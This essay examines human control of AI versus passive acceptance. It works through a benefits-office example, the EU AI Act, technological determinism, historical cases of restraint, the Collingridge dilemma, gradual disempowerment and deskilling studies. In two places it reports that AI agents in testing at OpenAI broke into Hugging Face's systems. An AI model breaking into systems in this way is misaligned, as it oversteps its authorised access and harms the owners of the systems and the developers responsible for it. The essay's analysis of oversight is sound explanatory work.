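# Human control over AI or passive acceptance of it: what responsible control requires

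## What human control and passive acceptance mean

Human control over artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability of identifiable people to change, limit or stop what an AI system does, or to change how societies develop and use AI. Its opposite in this debate is passive acceptance, in which people and institutions adjust to AI as it arrives and nobody entitled to make decisions about it does so. Lawyers, engineers, philosophers and campaigners often use these terms to mean different things. An invented but ordinary example helps to distinguish the meanings.

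A city benefits office buys an AI system to help process unemployment claims. The system checks each application against other databases and the eligibility rules, and flags some for refusal with a line or two of reasons. A clerk must sign each refusal before it takes effect. She gets about sixty flagged claims a day, which leaves her eight minutes for each, and she signs nearly all of them. She never sees the unflagged claims, which go straight to payment.

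To explain the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, the European Commission has published examples that include a system that flags benefit applications for possible errors or fraud and passes them to a human case handler. The Commission classes this system as "high-risk", a label that brings extra legal duties, even though a person makes the decision, because the flag determines who faces further scrutiny, delay or refusal. A tool that only summarises medical reports for the case handler is exempt from those duties, provided the handler has to review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. The classification therefore depends on how far the system's output shapes the decision, even when a person signs it. *Recital 58* of the Act explains that benefits deserve attention because claimants typically depend on the money and are in a vulnerable position towards the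 authority that pays it.

### Three levels of control

Whether anyone controls the system in this office depends on which of three things we mean. The first is the single decision about whether this claimant gets her money. The second is the deployment, which includes whether the office uses the system at all, for which claims, how readily it flags them, and who can suspend it. The third is the course of the technology, which includes which AI systems companies build, how capable they make them, how fast, and for what purposes.

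For a single decision, specialists would call the clerk a human in the loop. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define this as a person whose contribution is necessary for the process to produce a decision. They compare such a person to a gate, and a mandatory sign-off counts as one however routine it has become. A human on the loop is more like a switch, because the system runs by default and the person can correct or stop it. If the office changed its rules so that refusals went out after two days unless the clerk objected, she would be on the loop rather than in it, though her screen might look much the same.

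The clerk also has less control than it seems, because she can stop only refusals. She has no say in which claims the system flags, and a claimant who is wrongly flagged has already waited longer than someone whose claim wasn't flagged by the time the clerk corrects the error. Baum and Laux warn that a person in the right position also needs the capacity, information and authority to use it effectively.

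The person who reviews an AI tool's outputs usually doesn't decide how it is deployed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives a hospital example in which a radiologist overrides one of the tool's outputs, a governance committee limits the tool to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead suspends it. Correcting one report doesn't protect the next patient whose scan the tool misreads, however good the radiologist is.

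Under *Article 3* of the EU law, as the European Commission publishes it, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for private, non-professional use. In the case above, the software vendor is the provider and the benefits office is the deployer. The clerk is neither, because they are an employee. The roles depend on what an organisation does, so an office that commissioned its own system and put it into service under its own name would be both provider and deployer. It could then make changes that a customer has to request.

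Control at one level does not guarantee control at the others. Suppose the national ministry has ordered every benefits office to use the system. If a clerk had enough time to read each file properly and declined to sign whenever the flag was wrong, she would control the individual decisions, but the office could not switch the system off, however many mistakes she found. Or suppose the director chose the system after a trial and can suspend it at short notice, but the clerk has eight minutes per file and a supervisor who queries every refusal she leaves unsigned. Then nobody really controls the refusals, even though the director controls the deployment.

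Strength at one level seems to make up only partly for weakness at another. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approving each decision is the strongest form of control but turns into rubber-stamping when there are many decisions, while people who set objectives and review overall performance can cover far more cases but notice harm to an individual late. The levels can at least inform each other. If the clerk tallies the flags she rejected and the director reads the tally, her careful work on single claims gives the director a reason to change or end the deployment.

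The course of the technology is a separate matter, because an office could manage both its clerk and its contract well and still have no say in what vendors offer it. The vendor may have built its product on another company's general-purpose model, one that can do a wide range of tasks. Industry produced more than 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford University figures cited in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026). The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models, so a model loses the label as newer ones surpass it. The standard also changes over time for the AI Act's term "high-impact capabilities", which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A benefits office will probably never deal with the developer of a frontier model, but what such developers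 build this year affects what the office's vendor can sell later.

Vendors increasingly sell AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks of many steps and choose the steps themselves. At a panel reported in *Who's in charge here?* (Simon, 2026), Amit Goldenberg of Harvard Business School said that AI products range from tools like autocorrect to full-fledged agents. The flagging system is near the tool end of this range, since it marks a claim and stops. An agent in its place might request bank records, write to the claimant, weigh the reply and draft the refusal before the clerk saw the case. That makes it harder to decide where her gate should be. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the usual models of oversight came from systems with identifiable points for a person to step in.

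This has become pressing in late 2026. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) quotes a Microsoft estimate that about 17.8 percent of the world's working-age population uses AI. In July, AI agents being tested at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

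### What passive acceptance is

Passive acceptance means adapting to a technological change, by working differently or planning around it, when nobody with the authority to reject the change was ever asked to decide on it.

One of the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 guidelines for AI, says that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems. In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), the psychologist Joshua Greene says this choice has to be conscious: whatever machines decide, "we want to have decided that they are the ones making those decisions." He wondered what could otherwise violate the principle, since people build and switch on every AI system and so have in some sense delegated every decision it makes. Someone who operates a walking robot does not choose where each foot lands, but she has decided to leave the footsteps to the machine as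 long as they do not conflict with some higher command.

The same flagging system can enter the benefits office either way. In the first, the director runs a trial, compares the system's errors with the clerks' own, takes the contract to the city council and sets a date for review. That is deliberate adoption, even if the decision was a bad one. In the second, a routine update to case-management software the office has used for years adds a column with a risk score. Clerks start sorting their queue by it. After some months, managers plan staffing around the sorted queue and new clerks learn that a high score means refusal. By then the score has the same role as the purchased system in the first case. Many people made small choices along the way, but nobody with authority over refusals considered whether to base them on a score.

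A rough test for telling human control from passive acceptance is to ask who decided, when, and what would have happened if they had said no. People can answer these questions when there is human control, but can't answer any of them when there is only passive acceptance.

Resignation after a lost vote can feel much like passive acceptance. Suppose the council debated the system and approved it over the clerks' union's opposition. The clerks now work with software they never wanted and may have stopped complaining. But they know that a body with authority made the decision, and they can bring the matter back to the council or vote its members out. People's mood is therefore a poor guide to whether they have passively accepted a system, and even cheerful early adopters may have done so.

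Justified trust is harder to tell apart from passive acceptance because the two can look identical. A clerk who barely glances at the files may be following the machine out of habit, or she may be relying on a year of checks in which colleagues reworked a sample of flagged claims from scratch and found the system right more often than they were. Conn's interviewees did not think that people must control everything, and the philosopher Patrick Lin said that the amount of human control needed depends on the kind of decision. Trust is justified when it rests on evidence that somebody has collected and would end if new evidence went against the system. If nobody in the office would notice the error rate doubling next month, the clerk's confidence is probably habit.

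These distinctions are harder to apply when everyone decides deliberately but the combined result is something nobody chose. Each benefits office might adopt AI after a careful trial, partly because neighbouring offices have done so and the ministry compares their costs. Torreggiani and colleagues describe this pattern for AI generally, with the fear of falling behind setting the pace. They cite social media as an earlier case in which the gains went to those who moved first while the burdens fell on people with little say. The same offices can therefore adopt AI deliberately while passively accepting the direction in which the technology develops. Daly makes a related point about individuals when she notes that she could decide which stories to read on a screen without knowing why they had appeared there. Maria Alejandra Pinero De Plaza suggests in *AI is already here* (2026) that the greatest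 challenge may be this limited capacity to influence where AI is going, more than its adoption.

Adapting to AI is a problem only when it takes the place of a decision, since any adoption worth having involves some adapting. *Say No To Reckless AI*, a campaign declaration by Stop the Race to Replace, invites people to sign if they agree that humanity should not adapt to AI and that AI should adapt to humanity. The slogan is clear enough, but taken literally it would rule out training the clerks to use a system that the council had chosen for good reasons.

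### What "responsible" adds

A director who switches the system on and off on a whim controls it irresponsibly. The phrase "responsible human control" is meant to exclude her, but it has no settled meaning, and neither do related terms. Baum and Laux call the vocabulary "vexingly ambiguous", noting that computer scientists use "human in the loop" both for someone who labels training examples and for a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. "Human oversight" usually means the assigned work of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks, but definitions differ. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) defines it by people's ability to monitor, validate, intervene and override. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) defines it as supervision by at least one person who typically has the authority to influence the system. The benefits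 clerk would meet the first definition's criterion of validating outputs. But signing alone doesn't make her an overseer on Baum and Laux's reading of what the law demands, because they treat oversight as a corrective role for someone outside the default process who has a genuine capacity to intervene.

Broader statements also differ. An office could satisfy the Asilomar principle by choosing, once and knowingly, to let the machine refuse claims on its own. The campaign declaration asks for more. It defines "meaningful human control" as people having "authority and capacity to understand, guide, proscribe, and override AI systems." Leo XIV, in *A valuable tool that requires vigilance*, wants human intelligence, "with its conscience and freedom", to determine responsibly how people use technical innovations and where the limits lie, which makes responsibility a matter of moral judgment more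 than of powers. A simpler, intuitive answer when the stakes are high is to let a human make the final decision. *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, an opinion column in The Straits Times, says that even Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's signature on AI-assisted changes. The benefits clerk also makes the final decision, but she has only eight minutes to do it.

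A working definition can draw on all of these. Human control over a decision, a deployment or the course of the technology is responsible when there is someone who

1. has the power to change or stop it,
2. knows enough to use that power,
3. holds the power by an authority that others have reason to accept, and
4. answers for the result.

The benefits office shows why control needs each part. Without power, the clerk can object to a refusal, but a supervisor signs it anyway. If she can block any refusal but sees only a score, she doesn't know enough to choose which to block. Claimants may have some of the knowledge she lacks, for example that their address is wrong in a database. At the Harvard panel, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face similarly argued that if only a fixed list of organisations may evaluate AI models, society loses what members of the public could have reported.

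The third part is about where the power comes from. An engineer at the vendor may have remote access, understand the system very well, and quietly adjust it to flag fewer single parents, which may even be an improvement. But the claimants had no say in his appointment, directly or through anyone they elected, and they have no reason to accept that he decides who gets benefits. The council has a better claim to that power, whatever its faults. People disagree much more than this example suggests about how strong a claim has to be and whether owning a model could ever give a company one.

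If nobody answers for the result, a wrongly refused claimant hears from the clerk that she followed the system, from the director that a clerk signed, and from the vendor that the office chose the settings. Answering for a wrong refusal includes explaining it to the claimant and correcting it, as well as taking the blame. Whoever answers for refusals must also have the power to stop them. Otherwise, the office could make the clerk responsible for refusals she had no real chance to stop.

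"Responsible" has two ordinary senses. In one, a responsible person is careful. She checks, thinks about consequences and does not take on more than she can manage. In the other, she is answerable, which means that others may demand an account from her and that she faces consequences if the account is poor. A person can easily be responsible in only one sense, since a conscientious engineer may answer to nobody and a minister who answers to parliament may never have read about the system. The fourth part of the definition covers answerability directly. The definition covers care only indirectly, because knowledge makes care possible and the prospect of having to explain oneself encourages it. A director could meet all four conditions and still be careless. One could reply that answerability is meant to deal with carelessness. That reply seems good enough for a refusal that the office can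 reverse within a week, but it is much weaker for a mistake that nobody can undo, and the definition may ask too little in such cases.

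## Whether societies can steer technological change

Responsible control of AI is possible only if its development could take more than one course. Some people in the industry think it can't. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) liken humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. They argue that people can ban one technology and favour another, but that this only delays the stream's arrival at the valley floor. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the entire economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there, so they have an interest in being believed. The idea is also popular well beyond their company. The historian David Nye has observed that most historians of technology reject it, but that it can still lead citizens to think they have no say in how new technologies shape their future.

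Written out as an argument, the case for merely adapting to AI runs like this:

1. If a technology is feasible and profitable, someone will build it.
2. Whoever abstains bears the cost of abstaining without changing the outcome.
3. Nobody can foresee a technology's effects in time to act on them.
4. So the only rational course is to adapt.

Barnett and colleagues defend the claims about building and abstaining. The claim about foresight draws on David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, who would have rejected the conclusion.

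Barnett and colleagues ask engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", but if engineers can bring full automation forward by joining a company, its date is not fixed, and other people may be able to delay it. They concede that societies may manage to delay a technology or regulate its use, and insist only that societies cannot forgo it entirely when it offers large and quick advantages. That is a much weaker claim than the essay's title. Delay alone would matter to a parliament that gained ten years to write rules, or to a clerk who kept her job until retirement.

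### Whether someone will build it anyway

The claim that someone will always build what is feasible and profitable belongs to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society changes in response. Hard determinists believe that social choices make no real difference to either process. Soft determinists also see technology as the main driver of change, but believe that society affects which inventions catch on, how people use them and what effects they have.

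Barnett and colleagues come close to the hard form. Their best evidence is simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues make a similar point about GPT-4. They infer from the chip maker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train such a model first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

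This is good evidence that one inventor who declines to invent something will seldom prevent it, but weak evidence about what happens to the invention afterwards. Britain and the United States got the telephone at about the same time, but from 1912 the Post Office ran nearly all of the British network, while a private company dominated the American one. The GPT-4 example counts against the conclusion, because if nobody can train a model before the chips exist, whoever controls the supply of chips has some control over the models.

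Barnett and colleagues also point out that civilisations with no contact developed many of the same things, such as writing, metallurgy and the wheel. The wheel is an awkward example, since people in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay figures but, as far as archaeologists can tell, never on carts, probably because they had no animals to pull them. A determinist can reply that carts weren't worth building there. But whether most modern technologies are worth building depends partly on taxes, subsidies, patents and liability law, all of which governments regularly change.

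In the 1980s a group of sociologists and historians developed this objection into a research programme called the social shaping of technology. They held that the design of a device, and the direction of a whole line of innovation, contain choices that could have gone differently. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker's standard example is the bicycle. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled machines of the 1870s because they were fast and a bit dangerous, and many women and older men avoided them for the same reason. Manufacturers tried many designs before the low "safety bicycle" with air-filled tyres prevailed. The safety bicycle was better as everyday transport, but part of the disagreement was over whether a bicycle was for transport or for sport. It is still hard to prove that another design might have prevailed.

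However, a society can shape a technology without controlling it. Proponents of social shaping say the choices involved need not be conscious. Many small choices can shape a technology without anyone in authority deciding anything, as happened with the benefits office's risk score.

The political theorist Langdon Winner's essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" is about how choices about technology affect the distribution of power. It appeared in 1980 alongside work by Baker, Brooks and colleagues in *Modern Technology*, an issue of the journal *Daedalus*. As the philosopher Mathias Risse summarises it in his chapter of *Current and Future Approaches to AI Governance* (Voeneky, Kellmeyer and colleagues, 2022), some technologies can support quite different patterns of power depending on their design. Roads, for example, can connect a whole city or leave part of the population unable to reach suitable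 workplaces. Other technologies bring a particular pattern of power almost unavoidably. Winner's example is atomic energy, which needs industrial, scientific and military elites to provide and protect it.

Risse thinks AI is like the roads, and can greatly strengthen democracy if people make the right efforts. That seems correct for the benefits office, where the system that flags claims for refusal could also flag people who are not receiving money they are owed. It is less clear for frontier models, which look more like Winner's power stations in that only a few organisations can afford to build them.

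The historian Thomas Hughes tried to reconcile determinism with its critics by arguing that a society can direct a technology while it is young, but that as people build careers, factories and laws around it, the technology acquires momentum and starts to shape what they do. One of his cases was hydrogenation, a family of high-pressure chemical processes. By the early 1930s, the German chemical industry had put so much skill and plant into hydrogenation that it kept making petrol from coal, though imported petrol was far cheaper. In 1933 it secured a price guarantee from the new Nazi government.

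If Hughes is right, the claim that someone will build a technology anyway becomes truer as the technology ages. Believing the claim also makes it truer, because people who think they have no say will not speak up in the early years, when it would do the most good.

In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit also criticizes the Mechanize essay for ignoring how humanity's capacity to act together could change. He admits that humanity is not very coordinated at present but sees a trend towards more deliberate action. That trend is debatable. Drago's *Technocalvinism* relies on a more modest idea, differential technology development, which means speeding up protective or beneficial technologies relative to dangerous ones. This doesn't require the whole world to agree, because a single research funder can do some of it.

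### What happened when people abstained

The claim that abstaining from a technology is harmful and pointless is easier to test, because societies have tried abstaining. Barnett and colleagues list failed attempts. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printers, but Protestantism still spread. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and smugglers took out the designs anyway. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption, but the effort collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. Barnett and colleagues discount the case of nuclear power, which the United States nearly stopped building, because coal, oil and gas could replace it. They consider nuclear weapons the true test, because these have no substitute, and many countries built them.

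Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although President Kennedy feared in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five might have them by the 1970s. Restraint did not prevent the weapons from being built, but it has succeeded to the extent that most countries able to build them have not.

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that a modified bacterium might escape and spread disease. Researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety precautions for experiments judged riskier. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them within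 a few years. By 1982 patients could get human insulin made by modified bacteria.

The biologists therefore lost some months by abstaining, and nobody overtook them in the meantime. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article reviewing forty years of cases, attributes such results to the setting, in which the researchers formed a small community whose members knew each other and public funders could attach conditions to grants. But the article does not treat the outcome as proof of good judgment, because so little was known about the risk that the assessments may have been closer to a ritual, and humanity may just have been lucky.

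The Montreal Protocol regulated an industry that was already large. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this for years. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica, and in September 1987 governments signed the protocol, which required them to reduce CFCs. They later tightened it to require a phase-out. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and production of the listed chemicals has fallen by nearly 99 percent.

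Giving up CFCs was not a sacrifice, because the Montreal Protocol changed the incentives. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries switch. Substitutes also became available quickly. Cheating could be detected because CFCs end up in air that anyone can sample. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell again.

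The norm against heritable human genome editing, which alters embryos so that the change passes to later generations, has survived even though one scientist broke it. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared it irresponsible to go ahead until the safety questions were settled and there was broad agreement in society. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos. His colleagues condemned him, and a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison. Nobody else is publicly known to have edited an embryo that was carried to birth, although start-ups were raising money for embryo editing by 2025.

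Barnett and colleagues reasonably argue that human cloning would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage, so a generation of restraint is only weak evidence that societies can steer technology. The same argument applies to gene-edited children, who take about twenty years to grow up.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the hardest case for people who believe societies can restrain technology. It opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members promised not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it had no system of inspections. The Soviet Union, which had helped draft it, secretly expanded its own weapons programme at about the same time, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people,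 and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments understood the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in it, defected in 1989.

American restraint on biological weapons didn't change what the Soviet Union did. But the United States seems to have lost nothing by abstaining, since it had nuclear weapons and had concluded in 1969 that it did not need biological ones. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet bioweapons agency Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, neither side could give the other good evidence that it was complying.

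Restraint held, then, when outsiders could detect a breach and when abstaining was cheap, either by nature or because a treaty made it so. It also helped when few people had to agree. AI shares some of these features and lacks others:

| What helped restraint | Where it was present | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Few people or organisations to persuade | Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Present for training frontier models, absent for using AI or running copies of a released model |
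| Outsiders can detect a breach | CFCs | Partly present, since a large data centre is visible but the work inside it is not |
| Abstaining costs little | Genome editing, biological weapons | Mostly absent, since the advantages can come within months |
| Good substitutes | CFCs, nuclear power | Absent for the most capable general-purpose models |
| Public funders can set conditions | Recombinant DNA | Mostly absent, since industry builds nearly all notable models |

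*Social Control of Technological Risks* includes AI among "weakly defined technologies", where one name covers many activities with different risks. Rules aimed at the name tend to catch harmless activities and miss harmful ones, and people can evade them with small technical changes, as happened with clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research. A general ban on AI would have this problem in an extreme form. Narrower targets, such as training runs above a certain size or the use of AI in refusing benefits, are much closer to what societies have managed to restrain.

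Abstaining from something that brings immediate benefits is pointless if a company or country does it alone, in secret or unconditionally. Rivalry between the United States and China makes this situation common. Abstaining can make a difference when those who do it can make their restraint conditional on that of others and check that the others comply.

### Acting before the effects are clear

Collingridge described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can control a technology in its early stages, but they do not yet know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. Once they do, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted smog or leaded petrol. By 1980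 the harms were obvious, and whole cities depended on the car.

Collingridge meant the dilemma as a reason to make decisions that are easy to correct, a property he called corrigibility, though people often cite it as a reason for resignation. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes his definition. A decision is highly corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does only minor damage, which they can undo quickly and at little expense. People can make such decisions without predicting which mistake will occur. Collingridge thought corrigibility was equivalent to keeping future options open and to choosing systems that are easy to control.

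For the benefits office, a corrigible decision would be to rent the flagging system by the month, redo a sample of files by hand every week, and keep enough trained clerks to work without it. A much less corrigible decision would be to dismiss the clerks and rebuild the records around the vendor's software. The office might use the same system and get the same results in the first year either way.

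According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge also argued that technologies are hard to correct when they have long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and he found these traits in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. The data centres that train frontier models have at least the last three. He also worried about a "hedging circle" in energy planning, in which planners assume that demand will grow and build enough power stations to be safe, and consumers then use the extra supply, which seems to confirm the forecast. Competition makes correction harder still, because rivals stop looking for alternatives and put all their effort into doing the same thing slightly better, as happens in much of AI development.

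Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that deciding how much to spend on it requires the predictions that Collingridge thought impossible. Someone in 1908 could not have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, let alone decided whether the monitoring was worth it. If people know nothing about the future, they have no more reason to choose a flexible technology than a rigid one. This seems right as a criticism of the pure theory, but Croy thinks people are seldom so ignorant. The consequences of an electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the first cars. He recommends that developers always include some corrigible options among those they pursue.

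*Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways, and that even a disruptive innovation does not change the periodic table. Regulators can also bring a technology under control long after it is in use. By the article's figures, US deaths from respiratory illness due to coal-fired power fell from an estimated 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 under tighter controls, more than a century after power companies started burning coal. Entrenchment made control slow and expensive, as Collingridge said, but not impossible.

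Some of AI's harms are familiar in this sense. Benefits offices wrongly refused people long before they had software, so anyone could have predicted that a flagging system would too. Other harms depend on how people respond to the technology. Clerks' judgment may change after five years of signing off on a system's output, and a ministry's budget may change once it assumes the system will be there. The article counts such cases among the hardest, because people's reactions are difficult to foresee and their behaviour is difficult to regulate. It adds that catching up late works only if nothing collapses or becomes irreversible in the meantime. The dilemma is therefore worst for AI systems that could do permanent damage on their first serious failure, because there would be no earlier mistake to learn from.

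### What the case for adaptation gets right

Restraining a technology can cause deaths that are easy to overlook. *Social Control of Technological Risks* estimates that the Chernobyl reactor disaster caused roughly 35 deaths soon afterwards and about 4,000 projected deaths from cancer. It estimates that American coal plants killed more than three times as many people in 2010 alone. To the extent that fear of nuclear accidents kept power companies burning coal, that caution caused deaths, though hardly anyone blames it for them. Barnett and colleagues make a similar argument about AI when they say that full automation could bring medical cures that greatly extend billions of lives. Their forecast is speculative, but the reasoning is sound, because if AI will produce a cure, delaying it means that some people will die who could have been saved.

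Predictions about technology also have a poor record, including predictions of harm. In the 1979 symposium that opens the issue by Baker and colleagues, for example, the economist Albert Hirschman reported his colleague Christopher Freeman's view that people in the 1950s had exaggerated the dangers of automation, because the young computer industry was still creating jobs. Freeman thought the dangers might arrive now that the industry had matured. The physicist Harvey Brooks doubted this, pointing out that labour productivity had been growing unusually slowly in the country with the most microcomputers. Setting policy by either forecast would have been very risky.

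People learn a great deal about a technology only by using it. At the same symposium, Edward David recalled a visit to China where American scientists had questioned how hard the country was pushing new technology. "We would like to try it and see," their hosts said. That is a good answer if someone is watching the results and can stop the trial, which is roughly what Collingridge recommended. The best argument for adaptation is therefore an argument for adapting in a way that people can reverse, which requires an authority with the power and knowledge to reverse it. Even if prediction is hopeless, it doesn't follow that societies can only adapt.

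In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject technological determinism and expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They argue that new AI methods must first be turned into products, and that people and organisations then take longer still to change how they work. Factories took nearly forty years to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Safety requirements slow adoption further in fields where mistakes are dangerous. Societies should therefore have time to notice harms and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor favour making society resilient over drastically limiting who may develop AI.

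The 2026 figures only partly fit this. If Microsoft's estimate of worldwide use is right, AI has spread fast, reaching more than one in six people of working age within about four years of ChatGPT's release. But a count of users doesn't measure how much they rely on it, as Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out about an earlier survey. In August 2024, about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. The Microsoft figure is compatible with slow change inside organisations but doesn't demonstrate it.

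AI may spread with less delay than electricity did. In her post for Research Communities by Springer Nature, Pinero De Plaza cites a study of 130 technologies across 228 countries in which newer, smaller and simpler ones generally spread faster. A chatbot is very small and simple to its user. The benefits office didn't have to redesign a building before its staff could start relying on the risk score.

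Slow diffusion also gives no protection from what happens before a product is released. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. Managers of hospitals, courts and benefits offices probably do have the time that Narayanan and Kapoor count on, and can use it to decide what to adopt and on what terms, but that time is of little help against an accident inside the company that builds the model.

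## How control is given up without anyone deciding to

Managers who have time to decide about AI may never do so, because it often reaches them as a series of small choices that each make sense. Take the benefits office where a software update added a risk score and the clerks began sorting their queue by it. In the first year, a neighbouring office clears its backlog using the same score and the ministry asks the director why hers is slower, so she raises the daily quota. In the second, supervisors notice that clerks who disagree with the score take longer, and start asking them for a written reason each time. In the third, two experienced clerks retire and the director leaves their posts empty because the others are keeping up. In the fourth, she drops the training course on assessing a claim from scratch because new clerks hardly use it. In the fifth, the vendor doubles its price, and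 she finds she can't do without the software.

Each of these choices was defensible given the ones before it, and none was a decision to let software determine who gets benefits. Competition, defaults, loss of skill and dependence all contributed, though the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### Competition and defaults

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to lose ground to firms that give AI systems more control. They add that the law favors AI systems over employees. An employer owes its staff a minimum wage, safe conditions and social security contributions, but owes almost nothing comparable for an AI system. A firm would therefore save money by choosing an AI system over a person it considered equally good at the job.

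Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, imagines the end of this process in *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay from his newsletter Hyperdimensional. In his scenario, a company's AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and allocate its capital better than people could, even with AI's help. Human involvement then only slows the company down, so its owners have a strong incentive to stop being involved.

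The pressure varies between organisations. A benefits office has no competitors and faces it only because the ministry compares costs. In some industries, competition even favours oversight, since an airline loses passengers if its planes crash. Adoption figures can't show how strong the pressure is. The share of firms using AI rose from 8.7 percent in 2023 to 20.2 percent in 2025, according to OECD figures in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), but firms may have adopted AI because rivals did or because it was useful.

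That article, by the technology executive Tony Bader, is mainly about what happens before a person approves anything. A recruiter, for example, reads a shortlist drawn up by software. Suppose it has ten names from 400 applicants. The software has narrowed the field by a factor of forty, and the recruiter, who makes the hire, narrows it by a factor of ten. She can reject anyone on the list, but she can't choose any of the other 390 applicants because she doesn't know about them. This differs from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, because the other evidence never reaches her.

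Bader also argues that people stop objecting because the recommendation is clear, the deadline is close, and challenging the system means extra work. If managers have to defend every departure from the recommendation but never have to defend following it, they are personally safer following it. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how often this happens, but the supervisors' demand for written reasons is a clear example of the incentive.

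### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence that people get worse at a task after working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced such software.

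*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a retrospective study of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI, 795 in the three months before AI software arrived and 648 in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the later ones. The fall of six percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

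This was an observational comparison, so something other than the software may have caused the fall in detection. The doctors may have seen different patients in the later months, or detection may vary with the season. The evidence is also limited to three months before and three months after, in one country. *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging*, another review, notes that the recorded differences between patients and procedures should have raised detection. This makes different patients a less likely explanation, but only as far as the researchers recorded the differences that matter.

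A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres, a rougher measure than adenomas, which a laboratory has to confirm. The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3 percent of examinations before the software was introduced and 27.2 percent after it was removed. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with the software, then to 36.3 percent without it. After adjustment, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its initial rate.

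The two studies don't quite contradict each other, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software by their last test, while the Polish doctors were still using it in their other examinations. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the software is gone. That would reassure people who want to stop using a system, but it would be much less reassuring for people who supervise one, since they have to notice errors while the system is running.

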